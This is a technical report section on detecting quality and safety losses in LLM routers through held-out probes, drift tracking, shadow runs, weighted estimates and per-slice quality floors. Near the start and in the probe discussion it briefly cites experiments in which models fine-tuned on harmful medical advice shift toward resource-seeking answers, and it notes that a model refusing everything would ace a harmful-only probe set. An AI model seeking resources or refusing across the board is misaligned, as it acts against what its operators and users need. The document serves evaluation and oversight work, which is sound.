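Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness. The AI grader accounted for only 2% to 16% of it, so adding questions would help more than finding a better grader. Kaplan argues that a grader's biases cancel when it grades a model before and after a change. This argument is weaker for a router, because changing the route replaces one model with another, and the grader may make different mistakes on each.

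Kaplan trained the two models on harmful medical advice to change their behaviour. In a preliminary run that tested seven kinds of behaviour, two shifted clearly, but the overall score did not move. An operator that averages the results of all its test prompts can therefore lose the same information that it loses by averaging all its traffic.

### What a passing answer should look like

The best-known study with fixed prompts shows how much depends on the standard for a good answer. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, sent the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. These are some of the results for GPT-4, including additions from a later version of the paper:

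| Measure | Questions | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified a number as prime or composite | 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Answered a sensitive question directly | 100 | 21% | 5% |
| Wrote code that ran and passed its tests as submitted | 50 | 52% | 10% |
| Passed the tests once the researchers removed extra text | 50 | 52% | 70% |

Many readers took the first version of the paper as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that the paper had tested the models only on prime numbers. They added 500 composite numbers and found that neither version of GPT-4 could tell primes from composites. The March version nearly always guessed "prime", and the June version nearly always guessed "composite".

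The later version of the paper includes 500 composite numbers and still shows a large fall in accuracy. Chen and colleagues drew these numbers at random, so many were even or divisible by 5, and the March version of the model could recognise those as composite. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, had left out numbers with factors below 30. The size of the loss therefore depends on which composite numbers the test contains.

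Narayanan and Kapoor also criticised the code test, which did not check whether the code was correct. The June version added formatting marks around its code, so the code did not run as submitted. With the marks removed, the June version solved more problems than the March version. The change was still a fault for any software that ran the answers automatically, but it was not a loss of programming ability. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was hard to tell in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

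A set of safety probes containing only harmful requests would have the same flaw as the prime-number test, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The set also needs harmless requests that look similar, such as a nurse's question about an overdose, which the model should answer.

Any operator can copy a check that Chen and colleagues used. They ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey, and 2.8% of answers differed between the two runs for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the March and June versions, 27% of answers changed, far more than randomness would explain.

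### Changes in later services

Model services have continued to change under fixed names. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) used 14 opening prompts involving conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience. Another AI model played the user for 20 turns, and graders recorded good behaviour, such as suggesting outside help, and bad behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion. In results from August 2025, the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI offers developers for evaluating its chat model showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. In October, the model of the same name showed about ten times as much good behaviour as bad.

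The August results came from SpiralBench, an earlier benchmark that the study built on, so some of the reversal could reflect differences in how the researchers ran the two sets of tests. But GPT-4o's results stayed about the same over that period, which makes a change in GPT-5 the more likely explanation.

An operator can detect changes in individual models much more cheaply than this. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities that each model gave to its possible next tokens, tested whether the averages had shifted, and found 37 changes. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year for each service, compared with $332 for repeating 100 algebra questions.

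This method detects that a model has changed, but not whether its answers are worse. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, report the probabilities it needs. It also tests a model directly, so it would not detect that a router had started using a different model. An operator could run it on every model in the pool and send the full set of probes whenever a model changes.

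### When probes and users get different models

In the three-slice example, testing the strong model directly would still give a success rate of about 98% even after the router had stopped using it for safety-relevant requests. Test prompts therefore have to go through the same entry point as users' requests, with the same settings and instructions.

Kirgis and colleagues found large differences between GPT-4o in the ChatGPT app and GPT-4o through the API, although OpenAI presents them as the same model. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API, and it suggested outside help 40 times as often in the app. Research assistants had to copy messages by hand to test the app. Kirgis and colleagues note that outsiders cannot automatically test ChatGPT's routing of sensitive conversations at scale. An operator can run such tests on its own router.

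Probes that run with full reasoning could also miss harm that appears when a product shortens reasoning at busy times or for some users. Kaplan trained one copy of Qwen on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful and another only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the first copy gave the desired answer about resource-seeking 1.2 points less often than the second, which is within the noise. With reasoning off, the gap was 30 points.

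Time of day can have a similar effect when the cost weight rises with recent spending. Suppose half of the example's safety-relevant requests arrive in busy hours, when the router sends them to the cheap model, and the other half go to the strong model. The true success rate on these requests is then 0.79, with 105 failures a day, but probes sent at night would succeed at a rate of 0.98. This effect follows from how such routers set the weight, but no one appears to have published a measurement of it.

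Sending all the probes at once can also affect routing. If the strong model answers them, their cost could push later probes and real users towards cheaper models. In the earlier example based on Taberner-Miller's router, one expensive answer kept the dynamic cost weight above zero for the next 35 requests. An operator can avoid this by sending probes one at a time, at hours that match the slice's real traffic, and leaving their cost out of the spending tracker. Recording the cost weight with each result would show whether the probes covered periods when the weight was high.

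A probe's wording can also affect which model it reaches. In *When is Routing Meaningful?*, Huot, Kaisers and Lapata (2026) altered test questions in five ways, from typing errors to complete rewrites, and checked whether each router still chose the same model. On RouterBench, which has 11 models, a router that asks a language model to make the choice picked the same model for 59% to 62% of the altered questions, depending on the type of change. Random choice would do so for about 9%. They did not report whether the altered questions tended to reach cheaper models, but a carefully written probe could go to a different model from a hurried user's version of the same question. Technical vocabulary is a particular risk, because Kassem and colleagues could redirect almost any prompt to the strong model by adding mathematical or programming terms.

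Probes based on real requests, including their spelling mistakes, reduce this risk. The operator can also compare how often the router sends probes and live requests to each model. If the strong model answers 98% of the safety probes but only 80% of the live requests in the safety slice, the probes do not represent the traffic, or the slice's labels are wrong.

A single-message probe cannot test what happens later in a conversation. In Kirgis and colleagues' tests of the app, GPT-4o suggested outside help most often around the fourth turn and less often after that, while GPT-5 suggested it more and more often towards the end. A router that chooses a model for each message could also switch models partway through a conversation, so some probes need to be whole conversations.

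### Leaks and ageing

A router that learns from its probes can improve on them without improving for users. The risk is large for a router with a short memory. With the discount of 0.997 per request in Taberner-Miller's router, 300 probe results in a row would make up 1 − 0.997³⁰⁰, or about 59%, of the weight in its memory. Its estimates would reflect the probes more than the traffic until enough ordinary requests followed. An operator may want to train a router on extra safety examples, but cannot also use them to test it.

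Maintainers can also leak probe results into the router. If they adjust the cost weight until every probe passes, they have fitted the router to the probes, just as training on them would have. *PRISM* has a version of this problem, because a failed daily test triggers an automatic rewrite of the chatbot's instructions. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that repeatedly adjusting a system to a fixed test set can produce high test scores but poor results in use, and recommends a separate set that never influences the adjustments. An operator could use one set of probes to find and fix faults, and keep a second set only for checking whether the fixes work on other prompts.

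Even a sealed set becomes less useful over time, because users start asking about new drugs or new kinds of fraud, and published prompts can end up in a model's training data. Chen and colleagues tried to avoid prompts that models had already trained on by choosing recent programming problems. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends adding new examples periodically. Replacing the whole set at once would make the new scores impossible to compare with the old ones, so an operator should replace part of it at a time and run the old and new prompts together for a while.

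### Failures too rare for the test set

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so it may occasionally fail a prompt it usually handles well. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), an exploratory study of seven Claude models, ran each prompt three to five times. If a model fails a prompt one time in five, it still has a 33% chance of passing all five runs.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each prompt would produce a harmful answer, including for prompts that had not yet produced one. They used the highest of these probabilities to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts. Their method relies on each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplying the logarithm of the highest probability by about the same factor.

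For example, suppose the worst of 10 prompts fails one time in 1,000 (10⁻³), and the worst of 100 fails one time in 100 (10⁻²). If the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 1,000 would fail about 5% of the time, the worst of 10,000 about 13%, and the worst of 100,000 about 26%. The actual method fits a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

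Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. That margin is wide, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%, but an operator can still use the forecast as a warning when every probe has passed.

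Estimating the probabilities can take a lot of work. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated them from the model's token probabilities. An operator without access to token probabilities would have to sample answers repeatedly. A one-in-1,000 failure takes about 1,000 answers to appear on average, so testing 300 probes would mean grading about 300,000 answers.

The forecasts also assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the live ones, and hand-written probes do not. Jones and colleagues studied individual models, whereas a router adds variation because it can send the same prompt to different models. If a prompt reaches the cheap model 5% of the time, and the cheap model fails it 40% of the time and the strong model 2%, the overall failure rate is 3.9%, nearly twice the strong model's. An operator who repeated the prompt in a quiet hour, when it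 always reaches the strong model, would miss that difference however many answers they graded.

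## How can the missing comparison with the stronger model be recovered?

Held-out probes cover only prompts that the operator wrote. For a user's own request, the router's log contains only the chosen model's answer. If the cheap model answers all 500 safety-relevant requests in the three-slice example and fails on 200, the log does not show whether the strong model would have failed on 10 requests or on 200. The operator might conclude that the requests were simply difficult.

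Comparing the two models' averages in the log can be misleading. In an example where the router sends routine requests to the cheap model and everything else to the strong one, the logged success rates are 0.905 for the cheap model and 0.818 for the strong model. The strong model's rate is lower because it received only the harder requests, on which it still does better than the cheap model would. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes this as confounding, since the old routing rule influenced which results the operator saw.

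*Causal LLM Routing* (2025) trains a router on such logs by estimating the missing results and correcting for the old rule's choices. This correction needs similar requests that went to each model. If the old router never sent safety-relevant requests to the strong model, the logs contain no data for estimating its results on them.

### Why a bandit soon stops comparing

A bandit does occasionally try a model it has rejected. Each trial costs it reward, however, so a good learning rule makes few of them. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) describes a classic result that Lai and Robbins proved in 1985. In the long run, the most efficient rules try an inferior option about

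ln(T) / D

times. T is the number of requests, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how easy it is to tell the inferior option's results from the best option's. Ten times as much traffic adds only 2.3 to ln(T).

In the earlier example of a bandit that ignores what a request contains, with λ at 0.3, the cheap model leads by about 0.268. If the noise in the scores is normally distributed, this lead makes D about 0.39. The bandit would then send about 30 of the first 100,000 requests to the strong model, and only about 12 of the next 9.9 million. There is an 81% chance that none of those 42 requests, spread over 100 days, would be safety-relevant.

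UCB1, a widely used rule, explores more. It ranks each model by its average reward plus √(2 ln(t) / n), where t is the number of requests so far and n is the number sent to that model. In 100 days, it would send the strong model about 450 requests, about two of them safety-relevant. A bandit given the prices in advance could stop using the strong model altogether, because that model would need an impossible success rate of about 1.16 to make up for its cost.

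Taberner-Miller's router is designed to counter this decline by increasing a model's exploration bonus the longer the model goes unused, up to about 14 times the normal size after some 1,760 requests. If the router retried the strong model at that interval, it would do so about 57 times a day, but only about two retries a week would be safety-relevant. Taberner-Miller also acknowledges that under a budget, the cost penalty can outweigh the bonus and prevent the retries.

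### Why the averages can be biased

The few results a bandit collects can also give a biased average. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time, and a learner tries it once, then once more only if the first answer succeeds. The recorded average will be 0 with probability 0.10, 0.5 with probability 0.09 and 1 with probability 0.81. The expected average is therefore 0.855, below the true 0.90, because a failure on the first trial rules out a second trial that could raise the average.

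*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) found this downward bias in experiments with several bandits. The bias was smaller under a rule that allows for uncertainty than under a greedy rule, which always picks the option with the best average so far.

*Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) calculates the size of this bias for UCB1 and similar rules. Measured in standard errors, the bias shrinks very slowly, in proportion to 1/√ln(T). More exploration reduces it but increases regret. In the three-slice example, the paper's formula gives an average shift of about a twentieth of a standard error after 10 million requests. With UCB1, the shortage of safety-relevant trials is therefore a much bigger problem than the bias.

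Averages can also be biased upward, as *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves for cases where someone stops collecting data because the results look good, or reports whichever option came out best. An operator who stops after a good week and reports the winning model's average could overstate that model's quality.

### A quality drop that the router detected

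Taberner-Miller tested whether a router would detect an unannounced drop in a model's quality. The test had three phases of 608 prompts each. In the second phase, Mistral-Large's average reward fell to 0.75, about 18% below normal, while its price stayed the same. In the third, its quality returned to normal.

With a budget of $0.00066 per request, the router reduced Mistral's share of prompts from 71% to 50%. This was a partial response, since the weakened Mistral scored below Llama's usual 0.793 and cost about 18 times as much. The 50% is an average over the whole phase, so it includes prompts sent while the router was still learning.

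After Mistral recovered, its share rose only to 54%. The router's average reward in the third phase was 0.863, down from 0.885 in the first. In a longer test, the router returned to at least 97% of its original reward within 608 prompts after drops of up to about 17%, and within 1,216 prompts after drops of up to about 30%. A router with no budget limit kept its quality throughout by using Gemini more, but its costs rose by 24%.

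The router could respond because the drop appeared directly in the rewards of a model it was using for most prompts. It also helped that Taberner-Miller replayed recorded scores, so every answer received a grade. A live service might grade only a fraction of its answers, and only after a delay.

A drop confined to 0.5% of requests would be much harder to detect. Mistral's average fell by about 0.17 in the test. The same loss on 0.5% of its requests would lower the average by about 0.0009, 200 times less. Detecting it would take about 40,000 times as many graded answers. Only about three of the 608 prompts in a phase would be among that 0.5%, and the router would also need features that distinguish them from the others.

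### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, a second model also answers a live request, and the operator compares the two answers but shows the user only the first. Because both models answer the same request, differences in difficulty between requests cannot skew the comparison.

If the cheap model answers everything in the three-slice example and the operator duplicates a random 1% of requests, the operator gets 1,000 pairs of answers a day. About 950 are routine, 45 are hard reasoning and 5 are safety-relevant. If the operator could identify every safety-relevant request and duplicate just those, it would get 500 safety pairs a day from 0.5% of the traffic.

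The table shows how long each method would take to detect a loss in the safety slice and how many extra safety failures users would experience in the meantime. The estimates use the sample sizes given earlier and assume that grading is immediate.

| Cheap model's success rate on safety requests (strong model: 0.98) | Pairs needed | Random 1% of traffic | Every safety-relevant request |
|---|---|---|---|
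| 0.60 | 15 | 3 days, 570 extra failures | 43 minutes, 6 extra failures |
| 0.90 | 135 | 27 days, 1,080 extra failures | 6.5 hours, 11 extra failures |
| 0.95 | 590 | 118 days, 1,770 extra failures | 28 hours, 18 extra failures |

Smaller losses do more total harm before anyone detects them, because the time needed grows faster than the daily number of failures shrinks.

Two 2026 posts on the tianpan.co blog disagree about whether a 1% sample is useful. *Your Model Router Is a Load Balancer That Cannot See the Load* warns that it can detect only large losses. *The Router Is the Product* recommends duplicating every hundredth request, since even a moderately busy product would collect thousands of pairs a day. In the three-slice example, the warning is right about the average. If the models' results differ on 10% of requests, a day's 1,000 pairs measure the overall difference to within about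 ±2 percentage points, which is too imprecise to detect the true difference of 0.165 points. But the 38-point loss in the safety slice would show up within days if the operator looked at that slice separately.

The second post also includes an anecdote about an unnamed team whose router sent 71% of requests to a cheap model the team had never evaluated. User retention in one part of the product fell by four points, and for some time nobody could find the cause. The post attributes the drop to the router but gives no data that would rule out other causes.

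Real detectors would make duplicating flagged requests more expensive. On unfamiliar kinds of request, Zhang and colleagues' detector would flag about 13,600 requests a day. At a price ratio of 25 to 1, duplicating them all would cost 3.4 times the cheap model's entire daily bill. Duplicating a random 5% of them would cost 17% of that bill and give about 680 pairs, of which 19 would be safety-relevant. The operator would still need a random sample of unflagged traffic to cover the requests the detector misses.

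*Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (Lee and Wong, 2026) proposes a router that learns from shadow runs, which compare all the models on a random share of requests. The router updates its estimates using only recent comparisons. The sampling error in those estimates is proportional to 1/√(share of requests compared × number of recent requests considered), so reducing the share from 28% to 1% makes the error about five times as large.

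In Lee and Wong's simulation, which compared models on 28% of requests, this router earned 97.6% of the reward earned by a router that knew the true averages. A router that stopped learning after the first 400 requests earned 96.9%. The data were synthetic, and Lee and Wong caution that the result does not show how large the gain would be with real models. For tests on real data, they recommend trying comparisons on shares of requests from 1% to 30% and reporting separately on the group with the worst quality.

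### Shadow runs in commercial routers

At least two companies offer shadow runs as a product feature. LiteLLM's *Evaluate on Your Traffic* describes a tool that duplicates a share of a customer's live requests and uses an AI judge to decide which answer is better, without showing it which model wrote each one. Lo, an engineer at the company, explains in *Shadow Evaluations* that the tool can provide the comparison missing from the log by comparing a router already in use with a fixed model, such as the most expensive one. According to LiteLLM, 95% of the 272,876 requests its router handled between April and August 2026 never reached the most expensive tier.

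In a test on LiteLLM's own traffic, the judge rated the router's answer at least as good as the current model's in 88.1% of 143 comparisons, and the judging cost $1.55. The current model won the other 17, and the sample is too small to assess quality on rare slices, although Lo treats the result as settling the question of quality. With the traffic mix in the three-slice example, 143 requests would have a 49% chance of including no safety-relevant ones.

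A preference also does not show whether the better answer was good enough, so LiteLLM has added optional grades from 1 to 5. The tool reports results by request complexity, but if the complexity levels come from the router's own estimate, a hard request misclassified as simple would be counted among the simple ones.

Ramp's *Shadow models* describes a similar feature, still in beta, that copies a share of requests to between one and three other models. The feature compares cost and speed, but the AI judge that would compare the answers is not yet available.

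Neither company has published results for safety-relevant requests.

### Random choices with known probabilities

The operator can choose a model at random and record the probability of that choice, instead of running both models. For example, the router could toss a coin on a random 2% of requests and follow its usual rule on the rest. Every request would then have at least a 1% chance of reaching the stronger model.

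The operator can estimate how well the strong model would have done on all n requests in a slice by inverse-probability weighting:

V = (1/n) Σ Aᵢ · Yᵢ / eᵢ

Aᵢ is 1 if the strong model answered request i and 0 otherwise, Yᵢ is the score of its answer, and eᵢ is the recorded probability that the router would choose the strong model. If that probability was 1%, the answer counts 100 times, once for its own request and 99 times for similar requests that went to the cheap model. The estimate is correct on average because each request contributes Yᵢ/eᵢ with probability eᵢ and 0 otherwise, which averages to Yᵢ.

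Any one estimate can be far off, however. On a typical day, five of the 500 safety-relevant requests would go to the strong model. If all five succeeded, the estimate would be 5 × 100 / 500 = 1. But if chance sent only three and all succeeded, it would be 0.60, and with six successes it would be 1.20, which is impossible for a success rate. When answers either succeed or fail and the probability e is the same for every request, the variance is

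(1/n) × (p/e − p²)

where p is the strong model's true success rate. At p = 0.98 and e = 0.01, one day's estimate has a margin of error of about ±86 percentage points.

A doubly robust estimate reduces this noise by starting from a prediction and using the random trials only to correct it:

V = (1/n) Σ [mᵢ + Aᵢ · (Yᵢ − mᵢ) / eᵢ]

Here mᵢ is the predicted score of the strong model's answer to request i, for example from a model fitted to earlier results. Suppose the prediction is always 0.95. With three successes in three trials, the estimate is 0.95 + 3 × 0.05 × 100 / 500 = 0.98, and with six in six it is 1.01. For a constant prediction m, the variance becomes

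(1/n) × (E[(Y − m)²]/e − (p − m)²)

so the noise depends on the size of the prediction errors instead of the size of the scores. The table gives the margins for one day's 500 safety-relevant requests, with every answer from the strong model graded:

| Chance of going to the strong model | Strong answers a day | Margin, inverse-probability weighting | Margin, doubly robust (prediction of 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
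| 1% | 5 | ±86 points | ±13 points |
| 10% | 50 | ±26 points | ±4 points |
| 50% | 250 | ±9 points | ±2 points |

The margins for five answers are rough. A bad prediction makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. If the prediction were 0.60, the margin at 1% would be about ±35 points.

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) applies this method to contextual bandits and explains that it is accurate if either the predictions or the probabilities are good. A router that records its own probabilities should meet the second condition. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) stresses that the correction must divide by the probability the router used when it made its choice. If an operator recalculated that probability after the router had learned or the cost weight had changed, the correction would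 be wrong.

Many routers do not choose between models with usable probabilities. UCB1 and Taberner-Miller's rule always pick the model with the highest score, so the probability of picking a given model is normally 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues point out that inverse-probability methods do not work in that case. To use these methods, the operator has to add randomness to the router's choices.

The same weighting can correct for selective human grading. In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied companies that score every answer with an AI judge and send only some to people. If people review mainly the answers the judge was unsure about, their average grade can stay biased however many they review. Weighting each grade by the inverse of its answer's chance of review removes the bias, provided every answer has some chance of review. An operator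 could use this to decide which shadow pairs people should check.

Most published live systems that deliberately explore are choosing between things other than language models. Microsoft's Decision Service, described in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016), combined exploration, logging, learning and deployment. Two live content-recommendation products that used it increased clicks by 25% to 30%. *Learning to Prompt* (2026) describes a live tutoring system for high-school students that chooses among teaching strategies and explores 20% of the time. Its developers train it on a balanced sample of subjects so that the busiest subjects do not dominate what it learns.

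### Cost, privacy and the users who get the weaker answer

The table compares four options for the three-slice example, with the cheap model answering everything else. It assumes the operator can identify the safety slice perfectly and uses the same price ratio of 25 to 1. The cheap model's daily bill is 100,000 units.

| | Random 1% in shadow | All safety requests in shadow | Random 1% sent to the strong model | All safety requests sent to the strong model, with the cheap model in shadow |
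|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost a day | 25,000 | 12,500 | 24,000 | 12,500 |
| Strong model's safety answers a day | 5 | 500 | 5 | 500 |
| Safety failures users see a day | 200 | 200 | 198 | 10 |
| Who may wait longer | Nobody | Nobody | 1% of users | Users with safety-relevant requests |

Shadow runs do not delay the user's answer, but they copy the user's words to another model, possibly at another company. Ramp requires customers to record the content of requests. LiteLLM never samples requests from customers who have turned on log redaction, which protects those users but may leave out the most sensitive conversations. If so, the results would not represent the safety slice. Random assignment sends each request to only one model, but someone still has to grade the answer.

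Random choices can also provide evidence that shadow runs cannot, such as whether the user was satisfied or had to ask again. Users don't see shadow answers, so only a judge or an automatic test can score them. The second model in a shadow run must also be unable to act on its answer, or it might repeat something the first model has already done, such as sending an email.

Suppose the operator runs the strong model in the background on every safety-relevant request but shows users the cheap model's answer. If the two models' failures are independent, about 196 users a day would receive a failed answer even though the strong model had produced a successful one. For the same money, the operator could show users the strong model's answer and keep the cheap model's for comparison. This would produce the same 500 pairs and reduce safety failures to 10 a day, though some users might wait longer.

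A small random sample is easier to justify while the operator doesn't know which model is better, but it becomes harder to justify as evidence accumulates. Lee and Wong note that safety constraints may limit exploration in high-stakes tasks. Before the comparison begins, the operator can decide what result will end it.

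## Can limits on the router prevent the loss?

Monitoring and shadow runs reveal a loss only after some users have received worse answers, but an operator can also restrict the router beforehand. The simplest restriction is to lower the cost weight, though this doesn't guarantee any particular level of quality. *PROTEUS* (2026) points out that cost weights and confidence thresholds affect quality differently on different datasets, and that moving a setting steadily in one direction can raise quality and then lower it. An operator who needs a certain level of quality therefore has to test for it directly.

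### The cheapest router that passes a test

An obvious test is to try several router settings on new requests and deploy the cheapest one that does well enough. In *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) measured how often a router chosen this way later falls short. Their routers could decline to answer, so each set of requirements, or "contract", specified both a maximum error rate among answered requests (30%, 50% or 70%) and a minimum coverage, the share of requests answered (40% or 60%). They used recorded results for 19 task families from RouterBench, with a fifth of the data for building the routers, another fifth for auditing them, and the rest for a final test. They repeated this with 20 random divisions of the data.

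At least one router passed the audit in 91.8% of cases. When the researchers deployed the cheapest one that passed, it broke its contract on the final test 32.2% of the time. It missed the limit by 3.2 percentage points on average. These failures happened more often because the router answered too few requests than because it made too many errors.

Luck explains much of this. Suppose ten routers each have a true error rate of 33%, and the ceiling is 30%. In an audit of 200 answers, each router has about a 20% chance of showing an error rate of 30% or less. If their results were independent, at least one of the ten would pass about 90% of the time. The real chance is lower because routers audited on the same questions tend to have correlated results. Choosing the cheapest router that passes makes the problem worse. Cheap routers rely more on weak models, so more of them are near or above the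 ceiling, and those that pass are more likely to have passed by luck.

Hu and colleagues also tried choosing a router on one sample and auditing only that router on another. The chosen router still broke its contract in 21.1% of deployments, because even a single router just beyond the limit can pass the audit by luck.

A safety margin works better. With a margin of 0.10, a router must beat both limits by 10 percentage points in the audit. In the invented example, a router with a true error rate of 33% would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing. The margin also excludes good routers, since one with a true error rate of 25% would pass only about 6% of the time.

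Hu and colleagues' own rule, MARC-P, adjusts the allowance to the data. It resamples the audit results 1,000 times to estimate how far each router's scores could be off, and adds a fixed margin of 0.05. From the routers that still pass and cost at most 25% more than the cheapest of them, it selects the one that clears the limits by the most. If no router passes, it deploys none.

| Rule | Cases in which it deployed a router | Deployments that broke the contract | Cost per request (cheapest that passed = 1) |
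|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest that passed | 91.8% | 32.2% | 1 |
| Fixed margin of 0.05 | 87.7% | 7.3% | 1.4 |
| Fixed margin of 0.10 | 86.3% | 1.78% | 2.3 |
| MARC-P | 85.8% | 0.73% | 2.4 |
| Formal test, corrected for the number of routers | 78.4% | 0.12% | 3.2 |

The costs come from the experiments that minimised average cost, and each rule deployed routers in a slightly different set of cases. Where both MARC-P and the 0.10 margin deployed a router, the difference in their costs was within the noise. An operator who finds resampling too complicated can therefore get most of the benefit from a plain margin. MARC-P has a clearer advantage over the 0.05 margin when the audit is small, because MARC-P's allowance grows when there is less data.

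The same problem appeared with learned routers, which choose a model from the text of the request. On ten datasets from LLMRouterBench, the cheapest router that passed broke its contract in 334 of 983 deployments (34%). MARC-P reduced this to 31 of 828 (3.7%), but deployed nothing in 31% of cases, including every case on SWE-Bench. When its routers failed, they missed the limit by slightly more on average (7.1 points compared with 6.2).

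All these results come from recorded answers that the researchers divided at random, so the final test resembled the audit. In live use, both the traffic and the models change. Twelve of the 19 task families are subjects within a single benchmark, MMLU, so the evidence covers a narrower range of tasks than that number suggests. The routers also stayed fixed after the audit, whereas a bandit keeps learning, so an audit of a bandit covers only the version that the operator tested.

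### Conformal routing

Conformal methods use a held-out set of past cases to set a threshold with a statistical guarantee, without assuming that the data follow any particular distribution. Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, applied the idea to a choice between Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4, which cost 24.5 times as much. Their guarantee covers avoidable errors, in which the cheap model is wrong and the strong one would have been right. (They call sending such a request to the cheap model "unsafe", but the term has nothing to do with dangerous content.)

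A simple classifier scores each request by estimating the probability that using the cheap model will not cause an avoidable error. The router sends requests that score above a threshold to the cheap model. To set the threshold, Uddin and Bauer use a calibration set of requests that both models have answered. For each possible threshold, they count the requests above it and the avoidable errors among them, then calculate a 90% upper confidence limit on the true error rate. They choose the lowest threshold for which this limit is within the operator's tolerance. For example, if the tolerance is 30% and 400 calibration requests score above a threshold, that threshold qualifies only if there are at most 107 avoidable errors among them. This is an observed rate of about 27%, which leaves about 3 points for sampling error.

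With at least 90% probability, the true rate of avoidable errors among requests sent to the cheap model is within the tolerance. A poor classifier does not invalidate this guarantee, but the router will then send fewer requests to the cheap model. The guarantee applies only if new requests come from the same mix as the calibration set.

Uddin and Bauer compared this with the usual practice of choosing the lowest threshold whose observed error rate meets the tolerance:

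| Test | Tolerance | Method | Sent to Mixtral | Avoidable errors among those | Saving compared with GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 30% | Conformal | 36.7% | 28.0% | 35% |
| GSM8K | 30% | Usual practice | 59.6% | 31.7% | 58% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 20% | Conformal | 90.3% | 19.1% | 87% |
| MMLU | 20% | Usual practice | 92.6% | 19.6% | 90% |

The conformal threshold met the tolerance on both tests, while the usual practice missed it on GSM8K. The evidence is thin, because each result comes from a single split of the data. The tolerances were also generous. Sending every request to Mixtral would have caused avoidable errors on 35.4% of GSM8K questions and 21.6% of MMLU questions, and lowering the MMLU rate by less than 2 points was enough to meet the tolerance.

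If many thresholds are tested, the lowest one that passes could also have passed partly through the kind of luck that Hu and colleagues found. Uddin and Bauer mention a stricter method that works down from the highest threshold. With either method, the operator of a live router would need shadow runs to build the calibration set.

### Why an average guarantee can hold while a slice fails

Hu and colleagues' contract and Uddin and Bauer's tolerance both limit an average. If the two models' failures in the three-slice example are independent, sending requests to the cheap model causes avoidable errors on 8.6% of routine requests, 24% of hard reasoning requests and 39% of safety-relevant ones, for an overall average of 9.4%. With a tolerance of 10% and enough calibration data, a conformal router could send everything to the cheap model and still meet its guarantee. Even if the cheap model failed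 every safety-relevant request, the average would be only 9.7%.

Uddin and Bauer acknowledge that some groups of requests may exceed the tolerance even when the overall guarantee holds. Hu and colleagues also warn that a low average error does not ensure fairness between groups of users or show that a router is suitable for high-stakes decisions.

More cautious quality estimates do not prevent the loss. *Robust Batch-Level Query Routing for Large Language Models* (2026) replaces each quality estimate with the lower end of its likely range, which protects against overrating a model. But the router still maximises the average over a batch of requests, so a small slice of those requests has as little influence on routing as before.

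### A quality floor for each slice

An operator can instead require a minimum quality in each slice. The RouteNLP system from Guo and colleagues does this for six business tasks, with a minimum score for each, such as 0.90 for extracting names from financial documents. Training penalises the router for choosing a model likely to score below the minimum. Savings can outweigh this penalty, so the system also checks the cheaper models' answers and escalates those with low confidence. The developers calibrated a separate confidence threshold for each task and each tier of models, aiming to let through substandard answers no more than 5% of the time.

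The result depended on how many examples they used for each threshold:

| Calibration examples | Substandard answers let through | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.2% | 3.4–14.4% |
| 250 | 5.8% | 3.4–9.6% |
| 500 | 4.2% | 2.5–6.6% |
| 1,000 | 3.9% | 2.7–5.5% |

Guo and colleagues used 500 graded answers for each pairing of task and cheaper tier, which comes to 9,000 with six tasks and three cheaper tiers. When they tested the system on a different subject area, the rate rose to 8.1%, so the thresholds would need recalibrating.

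In an eight-week pilot with about 5,000 customer-service requests a day, the rate was 4.8% with weekly recalibration, and costs fell by 58%. Experts judged 2.6% of a sample of 500 answers unacceptable, compared with a baseline of 1.8%. The pilot was not randomised, so other differences could explain the change.

A minimum quality score also prevents only the losses that the score detects. On customer-service replies, the system's automatic score was 69.7, above the minimum of 65. But when experts compared its replies and financial summaries with GPT-4-Turbo's, they rated about 8% to 9% of them substantially worse.

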